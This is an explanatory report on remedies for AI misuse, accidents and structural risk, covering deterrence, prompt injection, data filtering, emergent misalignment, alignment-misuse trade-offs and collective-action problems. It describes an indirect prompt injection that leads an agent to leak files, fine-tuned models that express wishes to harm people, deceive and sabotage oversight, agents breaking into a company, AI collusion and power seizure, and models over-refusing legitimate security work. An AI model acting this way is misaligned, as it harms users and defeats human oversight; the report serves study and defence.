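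OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were similar. On 1 September the company judged that the model had reached its Critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to bypass its safeguards and get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring back up these refusals. OpenAI first gave full cyber access to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the companies in it, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how OpenAI vetted them.

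These restrictions also hindered honest users. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and Anthropic acknowledged that its public model, Fable 5, might refuse some legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the industry, which OpenAI tried to address with a more permissive model for vetted users. Developers also have a commercial interest in wider access, and Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue.

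One government order was much less well targeted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 12 June the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, including American defenders. By October it was offering successors to both.

Nobody knows how many attacks the companies' restrictions prevented, because there is no comparable period when the models were sold without them. The evidence on defence is better, and it shows that many flaws have been found but far fewer have been fixed.

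### What deterrence needs

Punishment can deter misuse if someone can identify the offender, the threat of punishment is credible, and the offender cares about it. A simple way to combine these conditions is to multiply the penalty by the offender's perceived chance of receiving it. Anderljung and Hazell note that US law allows up to ten years in prison for breaking into computer networks. If a hacker thinks the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected sentence is about five weeks, which the hacker may accept for a large ransom. Raising the perceived chance to 10% raises the expected sentence to a year, without any change in the law.

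AI developers can make offenders easier to identify by verifying customers and keeping records that they hand over under a warrant. However, these records also contain the private requests of honest users. Tracing text after it has left the model is less reliable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool, available when they wrote, that recognised only 26% of AI-written text. Developers should publicise that they monitor accounts, since monitoring can't deter offenders who don't know about it, but they should keep the methods secret so that offenders can't use the details to avoid it.

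Courts can punish attempts as well as completed crimes. When a filter only refuses a request, the attacker faces no penalty and can try another model. If the developer also investigates serious cases and reports them to the police, a failed attempt can have consequences.

Some people are beyond the reach of this threat:

- An attacker who expects to die, or who wants the world to know who did it, does not mind identification.
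- A criminal in a country that won't prosecute or extradite him has little reason to fear a foreign court.
- A hacker working for a government has its protection, so deterring him means deterring the state.
- Someone who is certain of escaping detection will ignore even a severe penalty.

Deterrence is also weakest where the harm is greatest. Courts can hardly punish killing a million people more severely than killing ten, and no punishment would repair the damage from a pandemic. Deterrence is more useful against fraud and harassment, where there are many offenders, most have something to lose, and punishing one can discourage others.

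The law can sometimes penalize companies that make a crime possible, even when it can't punish the criminal. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards. The law limits how much of a fraudulent charge the cardholder has to pay, so banks have a financial reason to invest in security. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to vet customers better, although it might also make them refuse more honest ones.

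### Signs that a remedy is failing

Each remedy can fail in a way that its owner will not notice without looking for it.

| Remedy | Sign of failure | Why the owner might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a capability | Testers draw the skill out of the model, or a rival offers it to anyone | The developer tested its own model only at release |
| Vetting | An approved account attacks systems that its owner has no permission to test | The activity looks like the work the developer approved |
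| Refusals and filters | One technique works on most forbidden questions; honest users leave or complain | The filter does not count requests that it failed to flag |
| Account monitoring | The company learns of misuse from a victim or the police | A banned user has returned under another name |
| Hardening | Attackers use a flaw that somebody had already reported | The vendor has issued a repair, but users have not installed it |
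| Punishment | Known offenders return, or investigators rarely identify anyone | Victims do not report the crime |

A fall in flagged requests may mean that fewer people are attempting misuse, that misusers have learned to avoid the filter, or that they have moved to another company's model. A developer can tell the first two apart by having testers send known malicious requests and counting how many the filter catches. To detect the third, someone has to count the attacks reported by hospitals, banks and other victims, whichever model the attackers used.

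## Techniques that work against both misuse and accidents

A company that monitors its models for accidents has already built much of what it needs to monitor them for misuse, since a lightweight filter backed by a stronger one suits both purposes. Developers can also address both risks through robustness training, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points), removing dangerous knowledge from training data, and limiting what an agent may do. How they should use these techniques depends on whether the adversary is the user, the model itself or an outsider with no account.

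### Instructions planted by outsiders

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to summarise her email. One message contains a line telling the agent to send her files to a stranger, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection.

The case resembles misuse because the outsider intends harm, but it also resembles an accident because the user is honest and the system behaves in a way that neither she nor its maker intended. It fits badly into Google DeepMind's scheme too, because the adversary is neither the user nor the AI.

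The usual remedies for misuse and accidents do little to stop an outsider who attacks an AI system by email. Vetting finds nothing wrong with the user, and the outsider has no account for the developer to suspend. Reliability tests on typical emails are little help either, because the outsider can keep rewriting the message until one version works.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 frontier models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding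 at least once. Newer models may do better, and the organisers held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers can ever fully fix prompt injection. It compares the attack with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that by telling the database which text is only data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that someone without its authority can trick into using that authority for them.

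### One technique, three adversaries

The first two columns of this table draw mainly on Shah and colleagues. The last applies the same reasoning to planted instructions.

| Technique | The user is the adversary | The model is the adversary | An outsider plants instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness training | Train on attempts to talk the model into forbidden help | Train on unfamiliar situations where it might pursue the wrong aim | Train it to disregard orders in the material it reads |
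| Monitoring | Watch requests and accounts | Watch actions and reasoning | Compare the agent's actions with the user's request |
| Red-teaming | Testers pose as malicious customers | Testers make the model attempt harm | Testers hide orders in emails, web pages and code |
| Removing knowledge | The user finds less to extract | The model has less to use, but its aims are the same | Little effect, since forwarding a file takes no special knowledge |
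| Limits on the agent | Give only vetted users the riskiest tools | Treat the model as an untrusted insider | Withhold risky powers while it reads strangers' text |

**Robustness training** needs examples of failure. Hostile users supply them, and developers can use each successful trick in the next round of training. Examples from a misaligned model are harder to collect, because its worst behaviour may appear only when nobody is testing it. Training a model to resist instructions that attackers plant in documents is also difficult. The model can't learn to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some, for example when they ask an agent to install a program from its manual.

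A developer monitoring a model that may be misaligned also has to doubt the monitor. Many monitors are AI systems themselves, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned one might choose not to report another model. When a model follows instructions planted by an attacker, the developer may blame the wrong person, and suspending the user's account would punish the victim.

Under Shah and colleagues' plan, red teams test defences against misuse by posing as customers. They get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in far more effort than they do. To test defences against the model itself, the team prompts it or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) to attempt harm, then checks whether the defences stop it. The result applies only to models about as capable as the one tested, so the team must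 repeat the test for each more capable model.

Of these techniques, limits on an agent's actions depend least on who the adversary is. An agent that cannot send files outside the company won't leak them that way, whether the cause is a dishonest employee, a planted email or the model's own aims. However, these limits don't stop the model from giving a harmful answer, which may be all a malicious user wants.

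Limits also make agents less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC's author cited one proposed defence against planted instructions whose inventor admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A company may accept that for an agent that handles payments but not for one that drafts replies.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject remains ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and used relatively harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version, which added a classifier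 to keep harmless documents in the final phase, took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that did not let them compare the possible answers, but their general knowledge did not suffer. They also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

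This is especially valuable for models with open weights, which anyone can fine-tune. An attack of that size took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since the biology dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied the missing facts along with the question, so a user or a misaligned model with a search tool could get around the filter. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics and blocked these answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied facts. The models were also small, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon.

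Filtering seems much less suited to changing how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Filtering would then be mainly a remedy for misuse, and against misalignment it would only reduce the damage that a model knows how to do.

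### When narrow training spoils a model

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when insecure code came with an educational purpose.

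The harm is an accident if a careless company chose the bad training examples, and misuse if a saboteur added them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced this misalignment in reinforcement learning by rewarding wrong advice. When they instead let models exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, the models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned.

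Later experiments differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Training on bad medical advice made all 12 misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports material produced rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on questions outside those subjects. The graders and questions varied, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but small models can clearly become misaligned after training on bad advice.

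Several repairs work whatever the reason for the bad data:

- **Stopping early.** In five of the seven cases where insecure code had spoiled a model, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier stage at which it had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. With medical advice, they never found such a stage.
- **Retraining on good examples.** Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples.
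- **Blocking a persona.** The experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified internal patterns that were present before fine-tuning. Blocking them during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced it.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on bad advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. A developer that checks for only one of these kinds of behavior could miss the other.

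### When better alignment helps the wrong person

Early stopping can also help a criminal who wants a model that quietly writes insecure code. If the model also threatened people, its users would notice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, stopping early preserved an average of 93% of the ability to write insecure code and avoided the behaviour that would have alerted users.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. They are concerned with future AGI, which they define as superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI may seize power for its own ends. If an AGI reliably does what its operator wants, a malicious operator can use it to dominate everyone else. A misaligned AGI would be of little use to such an operator, who could not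 count on it to carry out a plan.

| Technique | What it does | Effect on misuse, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest | Raises the risk, because the same method can make it less honest; requires access to the model's internals |
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on human or AI judgments of its answers | Raises the risk by making it more helpful to everyone; training to refuse is a counterweight, but cheap to undo |
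| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction | Raises the risk, because whoever can correct it can also give it a new purpose |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | Probably no direct increase, though it could preserve badly chosen goals |
| AI control | Limits harm even from a misaligned system | A promising way to reduce the trade-off, but hard to implement without other drawbacks |

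They think the trade-off is avoidable in principle. An AGI could serve the interests of everyone who matters morally, leaving no group for it to harm. It could also be aligned enough not to seize power itself, but not enough to reliably help someone else seize it. Limited goals might help too, since a system with a short-term task has less use for unlimited power. In practice, they expect the trade-off to persist, because anyone who can retrain a system can replace its goals.

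The argument that more obedient models are easier to misuse is weakest for ordinary customers. Developers also use learning from feedback to teach refusals, so a model that follows its maker's wishes more faithfully should be harder for a hostile customer to misuse. The argument is much more convincing for people who control the model, such as its developers, thieves who steal its weights, or anyone who downloads open weights. Wang and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, which shows that developers can build such models.

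Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung may also overstate how much safety research adds to the risk of misuse. Companies need models that follow instructions in order to sell them, and would develop many of these techniques even if they had no concern for safety, so only the additional control that safety research provides counts against it. They do not estimate the size of the effect and call the matter "necessarily speculative". They examined only a few techniques, and they do not think the trade-off is a sufficient reason to abandon alignment. They recommend that papers on alignment assess how others might misuse the technique, and that safety tests cover misuse by developers and people who steal the model as well as by users.

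### Budgets and teams

Suppose a company gives its accident team and its misuse team separate budgets, and each team counts only the losses in its own category. The company could then reject good measures and approve bad ones.

| Measure | Cost | Accident losses avoided | Misuse losses avoided | Verdict of separate teams | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor that serves both purposes | 10 | 7 | 7 | Both reject it | +4 |
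| Training that makes a model more obedient | 10 | 13 | −5 | The accident team approves it | −2 |

A shared budget for monitoring, containment and robustness would correct the first error. Correcting the second requires someone who works on misuse to review alignment work before the company adopts it. If the company releases a model's weights, that reviewer should assume that strangers will use the same techniques.

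Some work on misuse and accidents should stay separate, because testing a model that may be deceiving its overseers takes different skills from catching a fraudulent customer. Shah and colleagues also advise keeping red teams apart from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

Defense against planted instructions needs a named owner, because an accident team and a misuse team could each reasonably assume that the other is responsible. The best candidate is whoever decides what an agent may read and do. Often that is the company that uses the agent, which may have neither kind of team. SecurityBrief UK reports that the NCSC wants the designers and operators of AI systems to control which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger.

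## Remedies for structural risk and who would supply them

A structural remedy changes the rewards and penalties that many actors face together. Better monitors and sandboxes do not change the pressure on the people who decide whether to fund them. A structural remedy may be a norm, which people follow because others expect them to; an agreement, in which they commit to particular rules; or an institution, a standing body that sets, checks or enforces rules.

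Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, give a hypothetical example of a harm that calls for such a remedy. An AI system correctly forecasts that maize yields will fall by 20% within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. The forecast could push up prices, lead growers to hoard, and tempt a strong state to seize farmland from a weaker neighbour. Better engineering would not help, because a more accurate forecast would give everyone a better reason to act on it. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest releasing such forecasts conditionally and only to appropriate recipients, and working with the agencies that monitor food prices.

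The paper also shows how a remedy aimed at one wrongdoer can miss the wider problem. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used personal data to target voters, regulators concentrated on the illegal sharing of the data. Other campaigns could still target voters with AI if they obtained the data legally. The paper recommends independent regulators, liability laws, and international standards to prevent "ethics shopping", in which companies choose whichever code suits them. It calls these suggestions preliminary and describes global enforcement as the biggest challenge.

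Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, offers a longer list of proposals:

- An index would score countries on how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have integrated it, how sound their AI policies are, and how much people depend on it.
- Simulations and war games would let officials try out a policy and see how rivals might respond.
- Developers would pause at chosen milestones for extra testing, instead of stopping all large training runs at once.
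- States would limit the use of AI in safety-critical systems and ban it in areas such as nuclear command and early warning.
- An international body would bring together developers, policymakers and heads of government.

The index and the simulations would lower the risk only if somebody acted on their warnings. Kilian accepts that the scores would be imprecise and rest partly on expert judgment, and he sketches the index without scoring any country. The ban and the international body would address the risk directly, but they would need the consent of states that distrust one another.

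A structural remedy can also shift a harm instead of removing it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that when a law sorts AI systems into risk tiers, companies have an incentive to split or relabel a system to get it into a lower tier. Paz therefore wants regulators to simulate a rule before they adopt it and to revise it as companies adapt. The argument draws on how complex systems behave in general, so it gives regulators a reason to look for displaced harm but not an estimate of how much there is.

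### Four conditions for a working agreement

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that creating norms and institutions requires a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish breaches credibly. The White House accord of September 2026 meets these conditions only in part.

| Condition | What the accord provides | What is missing |
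|---|---|---|
| Common definition | The companies agree that each should keep its own models under control | Speed, so the race between the companies is not part of the problem they agreed to solve |
| Agreed lines | Four layers of control that each company should have | A level of danger at which a company has to stop |
| Monitoring | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | Any view of developers that have not signed, including every Chinese one |
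| Punishment | Bad publicity for a company that breaks its word | Fines, exclusion from a market or any other set penalty |

The accord does best on monitoring, because an auditor inside a company can see things that a rival cannot, although auditors can report only what they find.

Even an agreement that meets all four conditions may fail, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019. They urged governments to start work during a period of relative calm, to avoid arguing about procedure and substance at once. The accord came less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its drafters did not have that calm.

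### Why nobody pays

A safer AI industry is a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit does not leave less for others. Each developer would therefore like to free-ride, leaving the others to bear the cost. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to act on interests their members share for this reason.

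Suppose that five developers can each pay 3 towards a shared measure, such as a common system for tracking dangerous incidents, and that each contribution is worth 1 to every developer. The group gains whenever anyone pays, because a contribution costs 3 and produces 5 in total, but the developer that pays gets back only 1.

| Other developers that pay | Result for a developer that pays | Result for a developer that does not |
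|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In every row, paying leaves a developer 2 worse off. If all five therefore decline to pay, each ends up with 0, although each would have had 2 if all had paid. This can happen without any of them being malicious or careless.

A government could solve the problem by fining each developer that does not pay any amount above 2. But somebody has to detect the non-payers and collect the fines, and this enforcement is itself a public good that other governments would like someone else to provide.

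Olson noted another way out. If one member of a group gains enough, it will pay for everyone. A developer that valued each contribution at 4 would pay 3 without any pressure, and its smaller rivals would benefit for free. A very large developer could do this if it expects to suffer most from a public backlash against AI.

The developers could also agree that nobody pays unless enough of them sign. If the agreement takes effect with four signatories, each of the four gets 4 − 3 = 1, and the developer that refused gets 4. Once one developer has refused, each of the other four has a reason to sign, because otherwise the agreement would fail and it would get 0. Requiring all five signatures would give everyone 2, but only if each developer believes the others would abandon the agreement without it. A developer may instead expect the other four to go ahead, since each would still gain 1.

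### Which kind of public good

The example assumes that contributions add up. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett showed that public goods differ in whose effort determines the outcome, and that this affects which institution can supply them. The AI remedies in this table are inferences from his categories.

| What the outcome depends on | Example outside AI | AI remedy | Suitable institution |
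|---|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | A safety technique that one team discovers and publishes | A wealthy funder, a prize or a public laboratory |
| The weakest participant | Eradicating smallpox | Secure storage of model weights and containment of agents in training, at every developer | Minimum standards for all, inspection, and help for those who cannot afford to comply |
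| The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse-gas emissions | Monitoring, such as incident reports and tests of released models | A levy or legal duty to report, run by a public agency |

A good that depends on the best single effort is the easiest to supply, because one contributor is enough. Discovering a safety technique is a good of this kind, but developers also have to use it. If the technique slows a model down, every developer has to be willing to use it anyway, and the outcome then depends on the least careful one.

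Distrust is a bigger obstacle than free-riding for remedies that depend on the weakest participant. Suppose a containment measure costs each of five developers 3 and protects each from a loss of 5, but only if all five adopt it. If they all do, each gains 2, and none has an incentive to drop out, because it would save 3 and lose 5. But a developer that adopts the measure when another does not spends 3 and gets no protection.

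If each developer thinks that each of the others will independently adopt the measure with probability p, the chance that all four do is p⁴. Paying is worthwhile only if 5p⁴ is greater than 3, so p must be above about 88%. A developer that is 80% sure that each rival will adopt the measure should not pay, even though all five want it to succeed. Inspectors could solve this problem without any power to punish, because the developers mainly need to know that the others have paid.

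The result holds only if the careless developer gains nothing except the 3 it saves. In a race it may also gain a lead, which would again tempt it to cheat. Barrett puts goods that depend on mutual restraint, such as states not testing nuclear weapons, in a separate category. A limit on the pace of AI development belongs in that category and needs both inspection and punishment.

### Montreal and Kyoto

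The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-damaging chemicals, although Kyoto's parties also agreed on the problem, set limits and reported their emissions. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out almost all of the chemicals it originally covered. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising.

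| | Montreal | Kyoto | An agreement on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | A small number of chemical producers | Users of fossil fuels across whole economies | A small number of developers |
| Cost of complying | Modest, since producers could develop substitutes | High | Low for some safety measures, very high for giving up a lead |
| Countries with binding limits | All, with extra time for developing countries | Industrialised countries only | None so far |
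| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the restricted chemicals with members | None | None so far |

Barrett attributed much of Montreal's success to the trade restrictions. As more countries joined, a country outside the treaty lost more of its trading partners, so each new member made joining more attractive to the rest. Richer members also paid into a fund that helped developing countries comply. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could escape the penalty by not accepting a target for that period.

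The favourable economics of ozone protection also mattered. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more than it paid even if it alone cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The country therefore resembled Olson's large member, willing to act without waiting for the others. Better treaty design would have helped Kyoto less than the contrast with the ozone treaty suggests, because Kyoto's members faced much higher costs.

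Frontier AI seems to resemble the Montreal Protocol case in the number of companies involved and the Kyoto Protocol case in how much participants would give up through restraint. This supports starting with measures that barely slow development, such as sharing incident reports, and imposing a real loss on states that stay out. A state that expects a decisive advantage from winning the race would give up far more than a chemical company did in the 1980s, and a trade penalty might not persuade it to join. This problem is likely to decide the outcome of talks between the United States and China.

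### Governing without a government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed the assumption that groups need an outside authority to make them cooperate. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, which gave him a personal incentive to enforce the rule.

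Repetition helps explain such cases. Suppose that the five developers face the same choice every year and agree to keep paying as long as nobody stops. A developer that stops gets 4 in that year instead of 2, and nothing afterwards. If the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next is q, a developer that keeps paying can expect a total of 2/(1 − q), which is more than 4 whenever q is above one half. But a developer that expects one system to decide the race doesn't expect to face the choice for many more years, so the threat of losing future cooperation does little to deter it from stopping.

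Frontier developers have some of the features that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements. They are few in number, they know one another, and they already watch each other's releases. But they have no agreed penalties, whereas her successful groups punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. Governments also left those groups free to organise, while competition law may prevent AI companies from doing the same.

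Breaking a shared rule could do more damage in AI than in the cases Ostrom studied. One extra cow does a little damage to a pasture, and the village can correct the offender before the grass is gone. A single reckless AI developer might cause a disaster that leaves no chance for a second warning. Ostrom's evidence is therefore most encouraging for routine matters such as shared testing methods, and least encouraging for a limit on the most dangerous systems.

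### Who has the authority, the money and the motive

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers which actors, from developers to regulators, are best placed to solve each open problem in managing AI risk. It separates problems on which scientists disagree, problems where AI does not fit established risk-management frameworks, and problems where the answer is agreed but practice falls short. More research would do little for the last group, where somebody lacks the authority, money or motive to act.

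The table below applies that test to the remedies for all three framings. Its entries are judgments, and the motives in particular can change after an accident or an election.

| Remedy | Authority | Money | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: reliable systems and safety cases | Developer, over its own models | Developer | Developer, until caution costs it a lead |
| Accident: audits and minimum standards | Legislatures and regulators at home | Taxpayers, though regulators are often short of staff | Politicians, mostly after a visible failure |
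| Misuse: access control and filters | Developer, unless the weights are public | Developer | Developer, which fears lawsuits and scandal |
| Misuse: punishment | Police and courts, within their borders | Taxpayers | Victims and governments |
| Structural: liability and competition law | Legislatures, agencies and courts at home | Taxpayers | Weak, since each voter gains a little and each company may lose a lot |
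| Structural: dependence on a few foreign developers | Governments where the developers are based | Philanthropists, in small amounts | The people who depend on them, who have little influence |
| Structural: limits on pace or military use across borders | Nobody | Nobody | All states together, but none alone |

The last row is empty because, although every state might gain from a common limit, no body can impose one and nobody has set aside money to run it. The row above it is nearly empty because the governments with authority over the developers are not the ones that bear the risk of dependence.

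African governments seem to pay little attention to the risks of concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All of the strategies strongly emphasised economic development. When governments discussed risks, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and said little about power or dependence.

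Governments short of money for schools and electricity might reasonably put off dealing with structural risks. Iluobe and Selvan find that explanation incomplete, because dependence is building up now and large technology companies help decide which issues count as priorities. Their study covers governments' public statements, which may differ from their actions. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that African governments neglect structural risk more than others do. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that no national government could deal with these risks alone.

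### Where the money goes

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. For comparison, the British government launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million in 2023.

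The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main philanthropic funders. Many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information, and some money may appear in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | AI safety, among about a dozen causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advising large donors |
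| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing existential risk, including through restrictions on AI |

These five add up to about $525 million in 2025 and $1.7 billion in 2026. Coefficient reports a lower total for 2025 than the bulletin does because it counts a narrower set of grants. The amounts are large for a young field but small compared with what the companies spend on building AI.

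The table does not separate structural work from the rest, but the funders' stated interests give some indication. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours speed limits for AI, liability laws, certification of data centres and committees with a veto. These are structural remedies, and his fund would supply under 2% of the five funders' expected total in 2026. Its share of structural funding is likely to be larger, because the other four funders also support some policy work and the fund pays for more than policy. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the fund's 2025 money, $34 million, went to AI work of all kinds.

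Funding for AI governance also started from a low base. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts it at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes support for 60 organisations, some of which investigate large technology companies' hold on the AI market. The fund has 17 partners but distributed only €2.4 million of new money in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. FAR.AI, a technical research group, secured more than ten times as much that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

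Barrett's categories help to explain the imbalance. A foundation can buy a single best effort with one large grant, such as the $160 million that Coefficient gave to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. No grant can force the least careful developer to take more care, because foundations have no power to inspect or punish developers. They can, however, pay for the preparation that structural remedies need, such as draft treaties, inspection methods and advisers whom governments trust.

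The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its budget depends partly on the success of a company that a limit on the pace of AI development would restrain. It might fund excellent work on biosecurity, but it is unlikely to sponsor a campaign for such a limit. Governments have less of a conflict of interest, although many want their own countries' companies to win.

Kilian warns that officials may regard structural remedies as speculative until the danger is obvious, which makes them hard to fund. He recommends spreading the cost over time through evaluations at set milestones and safety requirements that governments can add one by one. Gradual steps would also reduce how much each party risks if another breaks its word. A developer that loses 3 because a rival broke its word can stop cooperating the following year, but one that has given up its lead may not regain it.

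## Technical research aimed at structural risk

Institutions depend on tools. A fishing treaty needs a way to count the catch, and a court needs a way to establish who signed a contract. Some computer scientists therefore try to reduce structural risk by building AI systems that cooperate better, or software that helps people and AI systems reach and keep agreements.

### The main agendas

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES, starts with one person delegating a task to one AI system. Critch and Krueger argue that this case will not last, because once one person can delegate a task this way, many others will, and their systems will affect one another. If a system could affect everyone, people with different interests will also want a say in how it behaves. ARCHES therefore lists technical research for every combination of one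 or many people with one or many AI systems. Shah and colleagues class most failures involving many people and many systems as structural.

Among other things, Critch and Krueger want to build an AI system that rival groups can oversee together, which they think could weaken the incentive to race. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a team that keeps some control over the winner's AI has less to fear from losing, and the leader can then be more cautious. For this to work, the losing team would have to believe that the winner will honour the arrangement.

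Later agendas name narrower problems:

- **Cooperative AI.** Two companies' AI agents might both gain from a deal but fail to make it because neither can prove it will keep its word. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed research on agents that understand one another, communicate, bargain and make credible commitments.
- **Risks between agents.** Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three failures. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a deal that would suit them all. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to.
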